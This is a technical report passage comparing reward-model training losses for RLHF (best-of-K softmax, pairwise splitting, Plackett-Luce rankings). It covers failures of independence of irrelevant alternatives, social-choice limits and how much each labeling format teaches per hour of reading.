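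But the model may have given response 1 a high score because it is good. Suppose response 1 really was the best, but the labeler misread it and chose response 2. The pair that ranks response 2 above response 1 is then wrong, and the pairs that rank it above responses 3 and 4 are right. The two correct pairs account for 35% of the downward push. With the best-of-four loss, responses 3 and 4 account for only 16% of the push, and the other 84% wrongly lowers the score of response 1.

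Occasional rejections of the highest-scoring response do no lasting harm if labelers follow the Luce rule. With these rewards, such labelers reject response 1 in 35.6% of cases. The loss pushes its score down by 0.644 each time it is rejected and up by 0.356 each time it is chosen, so the two effects cancel over many labels. They don't cancel if labelers reject good responses more often than the rule predicts, for example because a copied summary is quicker to check than a well-written paraphrase. The paraphrase then keeps losing while its score is still high, and it receives most of the downward push each time.

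An allowance for random answers, like the one Christiano and colleagues used for pairs, gives limited protection against labeling mistakes. If 10% of labelers click at random among four responses, the probability of the recorded choice becomes 0.025 + 0.9 P(b). This roughly halves the gradient from a click on response 4, because the model gives that choice a low probability. It reduces the gradient by only about a tenth when the labeler chooses response 2 over response 1, because the model gives response 2 a much higher probability. The best-of-K loss amplifies wrong choices between two good responses the most, and the allowance can't identify them.

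Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, want even more emphasis on hard rivals. Their claim that the plain softmax loss treats all the losers equally is true of its formula, in which every loser's exponential has the same coefficient, but not of its gradient, as Chen and colleagues' derivation shows. Zou and colleagues' method multiplies each loser's exponential by a second weight, which rises with the score a separate reward model gives that loser. A parameter γ sets how steeply the weight rises. If γ is 1 and the separate model's scores match those in the example, response 1's share of the push goes from 84% to 98%.

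Focusing so heavily on the strongest rival suits their aim of stopping a language model from giving harmful answers that closely resemble good ones. It would be risky with the labelers of 2019, because two of them named the same winner less than half the time, so the strongest rival was often the response that another labeler would have chosen.

### What a full ranking adds

A labeler who has already read four responses could also rank them. Suppose the ranking, from best to worst, is 2, 1, 3, 4. The ranking loss then adds the push from choosing response 1 among the remaining three and the push from choosing response 3 over response 4. The table shows the combined pushes if the labeler stops after the first choice, stops after the second, or finishes the ranking.

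| Response | Best only | Top two | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ranked first) | +0.763 | +0.763 | +0.763 |
| 1 (ranked second) | −0.644 | −0.488 | −0.488 |
| 3 (ranked third) | −0.087 | −0.201 | +0.068 |
| 4 (ranked fourth) | −0.032 | −0.074 | −0.343 |

Including the labeler's second choice in the loss corrects some of the excess downward push from the first choice. A best-only label shows that response 1 lost, but not whether it came second or last. When the loss accounts for its second place, the downward push on it falls by about a quarter. This partly protects against the strong-rival problem, since a labeler who slightly underrates a good response will usually still rank it near the top.

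The last choice mainly affects the bottom of the list. It pushes response 4 down hard, and response 3 ends up with a small upward push even though two responses beat it. Zou and colleagues object to this when the lower-ranked responses are harmful. If response 3 contains some malicious advice and response 4 gives instructions for a crime, the ranking loss rewards the model for preferring response 3 to response 4. They would rather reject both and train only on the best response.

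Their objection is right about the gradient, but I think it overstates the problem. The same ranking pushes response 2 up more than ten times as hard, so the gap between the good response and the harmful one still grows. To guide a policy that currently produces two harmful responses, one worse than the other, a reward model also needs to score the worse one lower. The objection is stronger when a team trains the policy directly, because an upward push can then make the harmful response more likely.

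Tang and Feng (2025) suggest in *Beyond Pairwise* that people can pick out the best one or two responses fairly easily but find it harder to order the rest, so a long ranking adds noise as well as information. This is a reasonable guess, but their experiments can't confirm it for people because a reward model supplied the rankings.

### Keeping the whole choice

The 2019 argument was about the labeler's time, and later work extends it to the information in each answer. InstructGPT split rankings into pairs, which still recovers the true rewards under the Plackett-Luce model. But Zhu and colleagues prove that training on the full ranking gives more precise estimates in large samples, at least when the reward is a linear function of fixed features.

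Tang and Feng argue more broadly against reducing choices to pairs. They point out that many academic projects score several responses to a prompt with a reward model, then train on only the highest and the lowest. In the running example, that leaves responses 1 and 4. This pair has a very clean label, but the network has almost nothing left to learn from it, because the current model already gives response 1 a 95% chance of winning. The pair therefore produces a push of only 0.047. Choosing response 1 from all four would produce a push of 0.356, two thirds of it against response 2.

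The Plackett-Luce loss depends only on differences between rewards, as pairwise losses do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes this loss but claims that losses on larger sets learn an absolute reward scale, which is wrong for Plackett-Luce. A single ranking also doesn't show how much better the first response is than the third. Training estimates such gaps from how often the order varies across many labels, whether those labels are rankings or pairs.

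Tang and Feng's own method accepts a single best choice, the top few or a full ranking, and the number of responses can vary from prompt to prompt. The developer can also choose the rule for turning scores into probabilities. With the Luce rule and a single best choice, the loss has the same softmax form that Ziegler and colleagues used. Tang and Feng report better benchmark results with an ordinal rule, in which only the order of the responses matters. Under this rule, each prompt has one underlying order, and the chance of choosing a response shrinks by a constant factor φ with each step down it. With four responses and a φ of 0.5, the chances are 0.533, 0.267, 0.133 and 0.067, whether the best response is slightly or far better than the next.

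Training a network with this rule means replacing the jumps in the order with smooth sigmoids. The push between the winner and a loser is then proportional to σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. It is largest when the two scores are equal and fades as they move apart in either direction. If a labeler clicks on response 4 by mistake, the relative pushes on responses 1, 2 and 3 are 0.045, 0.105 and 0.197. The softmax loss would push them down by 0.644, 0.237 and 0.087, penalizing the best response most. The ordinal loss is therefore much less sensitive to a clearly mistaken click, but a reward model that is confidently wrong will also be slow to learn from a labeler who is right.

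## The case against the assumption both losses share

The pairwise loss and the best-of-K loss both rest on the Luce rule, and therefore on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Critics of that assumption consider the choice between the two losses secondary. If adding a response changes the odds between two others, rewards fitted to choices from one kind of response set will mispredict choices from another, and more data won't correct them.

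### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the classic objection to Luce's axiom in 1960, a year after Luce published it. In the version that transport economists use, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus on the same route. Nobody cares about the color, so the two buses should be equally popular. The Luce rule keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at one to one, so each option must get a third of the commuters. The rule therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus. But half the commuters would still drive, and the rest would divide between the two buses.

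Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, apply the objection to text. Their example has three guesses at someone's favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog", but under the Luce rule it does.

Near-copies are common in RLHF because a language model that answers the same prompt four times will often give the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose half the labelers always choose style A, the other half always choose style B, and all of them pick at random among near-copies of their preferred style. When the labelers compare one A with one B, each wins half the time, so the learned reward gap is 0. When they choose among three near-copies of A and one B, B still wins half the time, but each copy of A wins only a sixth of the time. To match these frequencies, the best-of-four loss has to set the odds of B against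 any one copy of A at three to one. This gives a reward gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in favor of B, although the labelers like the two styles equally.

The fitted reward for A drops by 1.10, or ln 3, because of the composite rival in the Gumbel derivation. If errors are independent, three responses with reward a compete like a single response with reward a + ln 3, because they have three separate chances to impress the labeler. But a labeler who dislikes style A dislikes all three copies, so they have only one chance. The drop in A's fitted reward cancels the ln 3 bonus, which the copies don't actually get.

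The same labelers produce different rewards depending on what they are asked and how the team trains on the answers:

| Labels | Loss | Learned gap in favor of B |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | Pairwise | 0 |
| Best of three A's and one B | Best-of-four | 1.10 |
| Best of three A's and one B | Pairwise, winner against each loser | 1.10 |
| Full ranking of three A's and one B | Plackett-Luce | −0.42 |
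| Full ranking of three A's and one B | Pairwise, all six pairs | 0 |

Splitting the best-of-four choice into pairs does not help. When B wins, the choice gives three pairs in which B beats a copy of A, but when a copy of A wins, it gives only one pair in which A beats B. B therefore wins three quarters of the pairs between the two styles, which again gives a gap of 1.10.

Full rankings can correct the error because they contain every labeler's answer to every pair. Labelers who like A rank all three copies above B, so each copy beats B half the time. The Plackett-Luce loss errs in the other direction on the same rankings. Labelers who like A pick all three copies before B, and the loss counts each pick as independent evidence against B. InstructGPT's method of splitting whole rankings into pairs is therefore safer than the Plackett-Luce loss in this example.

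### One short answer against three long ones

Xu and colleagues tested a lopsided set like this on an actual reward model, using the single prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer in a few words, and GPT-4 added some background. GPT-4 also simulated the labelers. In 30% of cases they told it to imagine wanting a concise answer, and in the other 70% to imagine wanting to learn more. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether the set had two responses or four.

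The team used 800 choices in each format to train reward models built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The model trained on pairs almost always scored the GPT-4 response higher and predicted about 70% of the test choices correctly, which is about the best any fixed ranking of the two styles can do with these labelers. The model trained on sets with one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher, and its accuracy was below 50%.

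The reversal is predictable from how the choices are split. Three GPT-4 responses share 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%, less than the 30% for the lone GPT-3.5 response. A reward model trained with the best-of-four loss should therefore learn a gap of about 0.25 in favor of the less popular GPT-3.5 style. If the GPT-4 responses had shared 80% of the choices, each would have received about 27%, against 20% for the GPT-3.5 response. The model would then have ranked the styles correctly, though with too small a gap.

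The experiment demonstrates how the failure works but does not estimate how often it happens. It used one prompt and simulated labelers, and the researchers chose the three-to-one ratio. But Xu and colleagues also prove that ordinary sampling can create the imbalance. Their model has two types of people and two types of response, and each person cares only about getting the right type. In their simulation, 60% of people prefer type 1, and the starting language model produces type 1 80% of the time.

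Sets of four that contain only one type carry no information about which type is better. In the remaining sets, type 1 makes up 66% of the responses on average. If the two types had equal rewards, a Luce chooser would pick type 1 in 66% of these sets. People pick it in only 60%, so the loss lowers type 1's reward below that of type 2. In a mixed pair, type 1 always makes up half the set, so a 60% win rate correctly raises its reward. The best-of-K loss underrates the majority's taste more when the starting model already matches that taste more closely.

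With enough data, the policy in this model produces the minority's type almost every time. The result is this extreme partly because Xu and colleagues use a training objective that multiplies the reward by the number of choices but leaves the KL penalty fixed. As the data grows, the penalty becomes negligible, and even a tiny reward gap determines which type the policy produces. With an ordinary penalty, the same wrong gap would move the policy only partway toward the minority's type. Xu and colleagues prove the same result for DPO on sets of three or more.

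Some methods fail even with pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning, for example, uses the log of the policy's probability for a response as its reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer a type of answer with 10 possible wordings to a type with n wordings. Matching the pairwise choices gives the popular type a total probability of 15 / (15 + n), which is 60% when n is 10 but only 13% when n is 100. A long answer can be worded in many more ways than a short one, so Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favor long answers.

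They leave the design of a remedy to later work. They suggest only converting a choice from a larger set into several pairs, and they warn that this may have other flaws. Pairing the winner with each loser would not have corrected the result of their own experiment. Out of 100 choices, the 30 wins for GPT-3.5 would give 90 pairs in its favor, and the 70 wins for GPT-4 would give only 70 pairs against GPT-3.5. The gap would again be 0.25 in the wrong direction.

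### What pairs cannot reveal

Data on a single pair cannot show that IIA fails, because some reward gap reproduces any frequency between 0 and 1 exactly. If A beats B in 60% of comparisons, for example, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Three responses make a test possible because they have three pair frequencies but only two independent reward gaps. If IIA holds, the log odds of A over C must equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C.

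Labelers with reversed Gumbel errors, for example, pass that test on every pair but depart from the Luce rule on larger sets. The psychologist John Yellott proved in 1977 that if errors are independent and identically distributed, they must be Gumbel for the Luce rule to hold on sets of three or more. The near-copies create a different problem, because their errors may be Gumbel but are not independent.

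A group can also violate the rule even when every member follows it. Suppose half the labelers give style A a reward of 2 and style B a reward of 0, and the other half reverse these numbers. When choosing between one A and one B, the first half choose A 88% of the time and the second half 12%, so overall each style is chosen half the time. When choosing among three copies of A and one B, the first half choose B 4% of the time and the second half 71%. Overall, they choose B 38% of the time and each copy of A 21%, so the odds of choosing B over a given copy of A rise from even to 1.8 to 1.

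This happens because each half of the labelers has its own softmax denominator. The extra copies of A nearly triple the denominator for labelers who like A but raise it by only a quarter for the others. Averaging the two sets of probabilities does not give another softmax. *RLHF and IIA* wrongly lists such mixtures among the models that satisfy IIA. They satisfy it only if all labelers have the same reward gaps.

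Pairwise win rates also don't show how strongly people feel. If everyone chooses A over B 60% of the time, the average reward gap between A and B is 0.41. If half the labelers choose A 99.99% of the time and the other half choose it about 20% of the time, A still wins 60% of the time overall, but the average gap is 3.9. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that with two kinds of labelers, no method can recover the average rewards for every possible population from pairwise win rates, even with unlimited data.

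Choices from larger sets can reveal some information about preferences that pairwise choices don't. An even split between A and B might mean that labelers are indifferent or that they hold strong and opposite views. Adding two copies of A to the set distinguishes these cases, because indifferent labelers would then choose B a quarter of the time and divided ones half the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general result that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three choices can identify almost everything about the distribution of preferences. The best-of-K loss cannot use this information because it fits one set of rewards to everyone, so a team needs a different model to extract it.

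### Two properties with the same name

The name IIA refers to two different properties, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) explain in an appendix to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. RLHF satisfies one and violates the other. Xu and colleagues criticize it for satisfying the first, while Maura-Rivero and colleagues criticize it for violating the second.

Luce's IIA, the property discussed so far, concerns one chooser's odds of picking one option over another. A reward model with a softmax has this property by construction, whatever the labelers do. Kenneth Arrow's IIA concerns rules for combining many people's rankings into one. It requires the group's order of A and B to depend only on how each person orders A and B.

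*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's impossibility theorem to RLHF labelers. With three or more options, any rule for combining preferences that always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies Arrow's IIA must let one person's preferences determine the ranking. A reward model gives every response a number, so its ranking is always consistent. Any training method that respects unanimity and has no dictator must therefore violate Arrow's IIA for some group of labelers. This limit applies to every single-number reward, so a better choice model would not remove it.

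Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated a violation of this assumption with colors. Two of five people rank red first, then green, then blue, while the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The researchers generated 2,048 pairwise choices from this population, trained a reward model on them, and used PPO to train a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy to name the best color. When only red and blue were available, the policy almost always answered blue, the majority's choice. When green was also available, it almost always answered red, even though each person's preference between red and blue was the same.

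Halpern and colleagues explain the reversal with an older result. When the reward model can give each response any score and the pair frequencies are known exactly, the pairwise loss ranks responses by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn candidate. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. In the color example, red wins seven of its ten comparisons across the five people, blue wins six and green wins two. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these frequencies gives red a score 0.31 higher than blue's and predicts that red will beat blue 58% of the time, but red actually beats blue 40% of the time.

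Everyone ranks green directly below red, so green behaves like a slightly worse copy of red. In pairs, such a copy raises the better one's reward by adding comparisons that the better one easily wins. Copies in a best-of-K choice instead split the vote for their style and lower its reward. If the five people had chosen the best of three colors, blue would have won 60% of the choices and red 40%, and the best-of-three loss would have ranked blue first.

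Whether red is the wrong answer depends partly on values. Nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five people rank blue last, and Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favors this kind of broad acceptability. But the Borda winner depends on which other responses are in the dataset, which is hard to defend. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, so a small reward gap was enough to move the policy almost entirely to red.

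### Measured violations

Few studies have measured IIA on text, and most of them tested models. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, made almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of labels for a text. On two sets of customer requests, they measured how adding a third option changed the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival. Every kind of added option shifted the log odds, typically by 0.20 to 0.52, which was 1.2 to 3 times the variation between identical calls. Even an option from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted them.

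One of their tests is close to Debreu's example. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered Jev's probability for the correct label only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas the Luce rule predicts a fall to about 0.49. This small drop is much closer to what Debreu's example implies than to the Luce prediction. However, the paraphrase took about a third of the wrong label's share, while a perfect substitute would have taken half, so Jev did not treat the two wordings as equivalent.

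The team removed the dependence on the other options by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label, but the model then chose the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. A reward model also scores each response separately, so it cannot represent this kind of dependence. But choosing the correct label is a different task from choosing a preferred response, so the numbers may not carry over.

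*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes similar instability when language models answer a survey on values. In its example, a model asked how important family is gives "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. When the option "not at all important", which had little probability, is removed, the figures become 75% and 15%, so the odds between the two answers fall from 12:1 to 5:1. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test for models that judge responses. The test records a violation if a judge prefers A to B when the third response is C, but B to A when the third response is D.

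Evidence about people comes mainly from other kinds of choice. Rajput and colleagues cite research in which adding similar options or clearly inferior decoys changed the ratios of people's choices. Xu and colleagues assert that human preferences for text violate IIA, but they support this with the synonym argument and simulated labelers. Some violation seems very likely, because it is hard to see how people could treat two near-identical answers as independent rivals, but its size in ordinary best-of-four data is unknown. A team could measure this fairly cheaply by showing labelers the same two responses with and without a near-copy of one of them.

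### Possible repairs

Collecting only pairs is the simplest fix, and it prevents copies from splitting the vote. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for pairs, training on them recovers the right rewards even when the Luce rule fails on larger sets. But if labelers have different tastes, the rewards still depend on which responses they compared. Taking the majority answer for each pair before training ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, as Halpern and colleagues explain. That would put blue first in the color example, but it requires several labels per pair and discards the size of each majority.

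A team can also keep larger sets and vary the responses in them. With two A's and two B's, labelers choose each style half the time and each response a quarter of the time, so the best-of-four loss produces a gap of 0 between the styles. Removing near-copies would help in the same way. Random variation is not enough if the policy produces one style more often than the other, because the sets will still be unbalanced on average. The team has to know which differences matter to labelers before it can balance them, and styles are harder to detect than duplicate sentences.

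Economists often handle similar options with a nested logit, which groups them. For three equally good copies, it multiplies the ln 3 bonus by a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the model is the Luce rule, and near 0 the copies count as a single option, which removes the false gap in the example. Using a nested logit still requires defining the groups and estimating from data how similar their members are.

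Procaccia and colleagues propose a related fix for the pairwise loss. They prove that the standard pairwise method, with a small penalty on large rewards, is not robust to near-copies. Their version weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. It then multiplies each pair's loss by the weights of both responses. A near-copy splits the weight its neighbor already had, so adding it changes the other rewards very little.

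Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three kinds of labelers with different interests in food, art and romance. Under the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-copies put art first. The weighted loss gave roughly the same rewards with and without the copies. They caution that this one case does not show how common the problem is. The method also depends on how distance between answers is measured, because "Oppenheimer won the prize" and "Oppenheimer did not win the prize" may lie very close together.

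Modeling labelers separately addresses the mixture directly. In the example with three copies of A, a reward model for labelers who like A would rank A first, and one for the others would rank B first, regardless of the number of copies. This requires several choices from each labeler or another way to identify the groups. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person is not enough, but that two can be enough in theory, under conditions on how preferences vary. Separate rewards don't remove effects within a single person's choices. A developer who wants one policy for everyone must also decide how to combine the rewards, which brings back Arrow's problem.

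Maura-Rivero and colleagues drop the single reward and train the policy toward a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in pairwise votes on average. In their simulation, this policy chose blue whether or not green was available. When the population's preferences formed a cycle, so that each color lost to one of the others, the policy named each about a third of the time, whereas the RLHF policy settled on one arbitrarily. The method needs only pairwise preferences. Exact copies of a response do not affect it, but according to Halpern and colleagues, approximate copies can, however close they are to the original.

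## How much each format teaches per label and per hour of reading

If labelers follow the Luce rule and make enough best-of-K choices, splitting those choices into pairs leads to the same rewards as the softmax loss.

Since splitting pairs the winner with each loser, two particular responses i and j form a pair only when one of them wins. Among those choices, the share that goes to i is

P(i chosen | i or j chosen) = exp(r_i) / ( exp(r_i) + exp(r_j) ) = σ(r_i − r_j)

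because both choice probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. This is the Bradley-Terry probability, so the pairwise loss is lowest at the right reward gap.

*Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024), a paper on deciding which products to offer shoppers, gives a bound that weakens as the number of relevant choices falls. After v choices that i or j won, the chance that i's observed share of them is too high by η or more is at most exp(−2vη²). In the running example, about 881 of 1,000 choices go to response 1 or 2 and only about 119 to response 3 or 4. For an error of 0.1, the bound is practically zero for the first pair and 9% for the second. Best-of-four labels therefore give little information about the order of the weak responses, whichever loss the team uses.

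### Which pairs to keep

Some ways of splitting a ranking into pairs give the wrong rewards even when the Plackett-Luce model holds. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, proved that pairing the winner with each loser gives correct rewards, as does using every pair in a full ranking. Using only neighboring pairs fails unless all the options are equally good. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, found the exact condition for correct rewards. A method that pairs the response at a given rank with any response below it must pair it with all of them and weight those pairs equally.

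The table shows how large the errors can be when three responses, A, B and C, have strengths (exponentials of their rewards) of 4, 2 and 1. It gives the odds in the pairs that each rule keeps from full rankings.

| Pairs kept | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner against each loser | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| All pairs | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Neighbors only | 1.72 | 1.84 | 2.75 |
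| Best against worst only | 3.33 | 2.40 | 8.00 |

The first two rows are correct. The last rule keeps A and C only when they finish at opposite ends of the ranking, and these rankings favor A more than the others do. Tang and Feng objected to training on only the best and worst responses because it wastes the ones in between. Under the Plackett-Luce model, training this way also exaggerates the reward gaps.

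### Where the two losses part

If labelers don't follow the Luce rule, no set of rewards fits every choice, and the two losses give different rewards when the sets of responses labelers choose from vary, as they do in practice. Minimizing the softmax loss makes the predicted number of wins for each response match the actual number. Minimizing the pairwise loss does the same for wins in pairs. If all the choices came from the same four responses, both losses would give each response a reward equal to the log of its share of wins, whether or not the Luce rule held.

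In the near-copies example from the previous section, half the labelers prefer style A and half prefer style B. Suppose half of the questions show one A and one B, and the other half show three near-copies of A and one B. The two-way questions alone give a reward gap of 0, and the four-way questions alone give a gap of 1.10 in favor of B. Training on both with the softmax loss gives 0.55. Splitting each four-way choice into pairs gives 0.69, because a win for B produces three pairs in its favor. Dividing each question's loss by its number of pairs, as InstructGPT did, lowers the gap to 0.41, but there is no basis for calling any of these values correct.

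The distribution of the errors also matters. Zhao and Xia prove that with normally distributed errors, the only safe way to split rankings into pairs is to take all pairs from full rankings and weight them equally. Winner-against-loser pairs lead to wrong rewards even if the loss uses the correct formula for normal errors. The reversed Gumbel errors described earlier have a similar effect. With true rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the gaps should all be 1, but training with either loss on best-of-four choices gives gaps of 1.06, 1.54 and 2.14. All pairs from full rankings would give the right gaps.

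Azari Soufiani and colleagues saw a disagreement of this kind in human data. On simulated rankings of ten options, their all-pairs method was as accurate as fitting the full Plackett-Luce likelihood. On 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the all-pairs method did worse. They concluded that the two methods could not be expected to converge, because the Plackett-Luce model fits the sushi data badly. They measured accuracy against the full-likelihood fit to all 5,000 rankings, so the test cannot show which method came closer to what people like.

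### The theorems of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao

A team with a few thousand labels needs reward estimates that converge quickly to the right values as labels are added, which is a stronger requirement than reaching those values with unlimited data.

Zhu and colleagues studied how quickly they do, assuming that labelers follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is linear. A linear reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features of the prompt and response. This amounts to freezing the language model and training only its final layer. For n pairs, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

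error ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) )

The error here is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps over the pairs in the training data, C is a constant, and γ gets smaller as the possible rewards get larger. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

For full rankings of K responses, the corresponding bound has an extra factor of K², or 16 when K is 4, that the bound for rankings split into pairs lacks. This factor may not reflect a real advantage for splitting, because Zhu and colleagues think their analysis of the full-ranking loss is loose. They also show that the full-ranking loss has lower variance in large samples. It maximizes the probability of the ranking that the labeler gave, whereas splitting treats dependent pairs as if they were independent. Their large-sample theorem covers only full rankings, but by the same general principle, splitting a best-of-K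 choice cannot do better than the softmax loss in large samples if the Luce rule holds.

They checked the result on simulated data, drawing the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional normal distribution. With 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine responses, both methods' errors shrank as the data grew. The full-ranking loss had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine responses.

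In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues also prove that in one problem with four possible responses, a greedy policy, which always chooses the response with the highest fitted reward, loses at least 0.1 in expected reward however many comparisons the team collects. A response that appears in very few comparisons may win them by luck, and the greedy policy will then choose it. In a simulation with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, the reward error fell as the number of comparisons grew, but the greedy policy stayed poor.

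Their remedy, called pessimism, is to choose the policy whose worst case is best across every set of rewards within the error bound. This policy's shortfall does shrink as the data grows. They regard penalties that keep the policy near its starting model, such as the KL penalty, as a practical substitute. The failure can occur with rankings as well as with pairs, so more precise labels don't remove the need for the penalty.

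### What one choice is worth in pairs

Zhu and colleagues' variance result gives the direction of the difference between the losses but not a convenient measure of its size. The calculation below, which is original to this report, assumes that the Luce rule holds and that the responses have nearly equal rewards, which is plausible when a single policy generates them all.

Fisher information is the standard measure of how much a label teaches about the rewards. It is the variance of the loss's slope at the true rewards, and a label with twice as much of it can replace two labels. Among K equally good responses, each wins with probability 1/K, so the slope for each score has a variance of (1/K)(1 − 1/K). Adding this up over all K responses gives (K − 1)/K. For a pair, the total is 1/2. One best-of-K choice is therefore worth

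( (K − 1)/K ) / ( 1/2 ) = 2(K − 1)/K

pairs drawn at random from the same responses. This is 1.5 when K is 4 and 1.78 when K is 9, and it never reaches 2. A ranking of four adds a choice among three and a choice between two, for a total of 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 1.917, which is worth about 3.8 pairs.

The next table compares these values with the number of pairs each label implies. A label that ranks the top m of K responses implies m(2K − m − 1)/2 pairs, according to *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019).

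| Label | Pairs implied | Worth, with its own loss | Worth, split with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Top two of four, in order | 5 | 2.83 | 2.78 |
| Full ranking of four | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 |
| Full ranking of nine | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

The pairs implied by a ranking carry overlapping information. If response 1 has already beaten response 2, this labeler probably rates response 1 highly, so its chance of also beating response 3 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Counting a ranking of nine responses as 36 independent comparisons therefore overstates its value about threefold.

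Splitting a best-of-four choice into three pairs loses no information when the rewards are exactly equal. The pairs push the winner's score up by 1.5 and each loser's down by 0.5, while the softmax loss pushes them by 0.75 and 0.25. Each pairwise push is twice the softmax one, so changing the learning rate makes them identical. Splitting a full ranking into pairs loses only 6% of the information for four responses and about 12% for nine, which fits the pattern in Zhu and colleagues' simulation.

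Weighting the pairs so that each of the labeler's successive picks counts about equally avoids most of this loss, as Khetan and Oh (2016) show in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*. In a ranking of four, the winner's three pairs get a weight of 1/3 each, the runner-up's two pairs get 1/2 each, and the last pair gets 1. These weights raise the value in the table from 3.60 to 3.72. Khetan and Oh simulated 128,000 people who each ranked their favorites from a set of 128 items. Estimates from the weighted pairs were as accurate as those from the full likelihood, while estimates from equally weighted pairs were less accurate. Their lower limit on the error of any unbiased estimate implies the same values of 1.5 for best-of-four choices and 3.8 for full rankings.

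The values change when the responses differ more in quality. Suppose the reward is proportional to one feature, which equals 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the four responses, and the factor of proportionality must be learned in training. If the true factor is 1, a best-of-four choice gives as much information as 2.0 random pairs, and splitting it into pairs loses 9% of that information, so the softmax loss has a modest advantage here.

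An advantage of this size could easily disappear in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) describes work by Lee, Yi and Oh that found theoretical gains from longer rankings when the options are chosen to be informative. But in that work's experiments, training on pairs split from those rankings was faster and gave better results.

### The price of reading

Suppose reading is the only cost, and a prompt takes time a to read and each response takes time b. A separate pair costs a + 2b, and a best-of-K choice costs a + Kb. The larger set teaches more per hour if

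2(K − 1)/K × (a + 2b) > a + Kb

which simplifies to a > (K − 2)b. Best-of-four therefore beats separate pairs only when the prompt takes longer to read than two responses. For best-of-nine, the prompt must take longer than seven. Among all set sizes, two is the best choice if the prompt is shorter than one response, three if it is as long as one to five responses, and four if it is as long as five to eleven.

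The table applies this to four cases, assuming that reading time is proportional to text length. The first and last cases are invented, and the middle two use the longest texts from Ziegler and colleagues' tasks. The last three columns show how much text a labeler must read to provide as much information as one pair.

| Task | Prompt | Each response | Separate pairs | Best of four | Full ranking of four |
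|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long article, short summaries | 1,000 words | 50 words | 1,100 | 800 | 313 |
| 2019 summarization | 500 tokens | 75 tokens | 650 | 533 | 209 |
| 2019 style tasks | 64 tokens | 24 tokens | 112 | 107 | 42 |
| Short question, long answers | 20 words | 300 words | 620 | 813 | 318 |

Best-of-four saves more than a quarter of the reading for the long article but requires nearly a third more for the short question. In the 2019 tasks, it saves about 18% for summarization and 5% for style.

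Full rankings provide the most information per hour of reading in every row, even when the shared prompt is very short, because the labeler answers more questions about text they have already read. By this measure, asking only for the best of four responses loses most of the information the labeler could have given after reading them. Ranking takes longer than choosing the best, but the table doesn't include that extra time.

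The comparison with separate pairs also makes best-of-four look better than it should, because pairs can share a prompt too. A labeler who has read one article and four summaries could compare the first summary with the second and the third with the fourth. This yields two pairs for the same amount of reading, while a best-of-four choice is worth 1.5. The two results are independent under the Plackett-Luce model because no summary appears in both pairs. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses the same method to extract independent pairs from rankings.

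I think the most serious weakness in the reading-time argument is that it justifies showing labelers several responses to the same prompt, but doesn't justify asking them only which is best.

Best-of-four could still yield more information per hour than two pairs, but only if one four-way choice takes no longer than one two-way choice and each decision takes more than half as long as all the reading. If the labeler keeps a favorite in mind and compares it with each new response, a best-of-four choice takes three decisions, and two pairs take less time and yield more information.

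### What the calculation omits

The calculation assumes that people judge four responses as carefully as two. Fisher information is inversely proportional to the square of the noise scale, so the 1.5-fold advantage disappears if a labeler's errors spread 22% wider with four responses on the screen. The low agreement among Ziegler and colleagues' labelers is a reason for concern, but the same people did not judge pairs of the same responses, so we can't tell whether the set size caused it.

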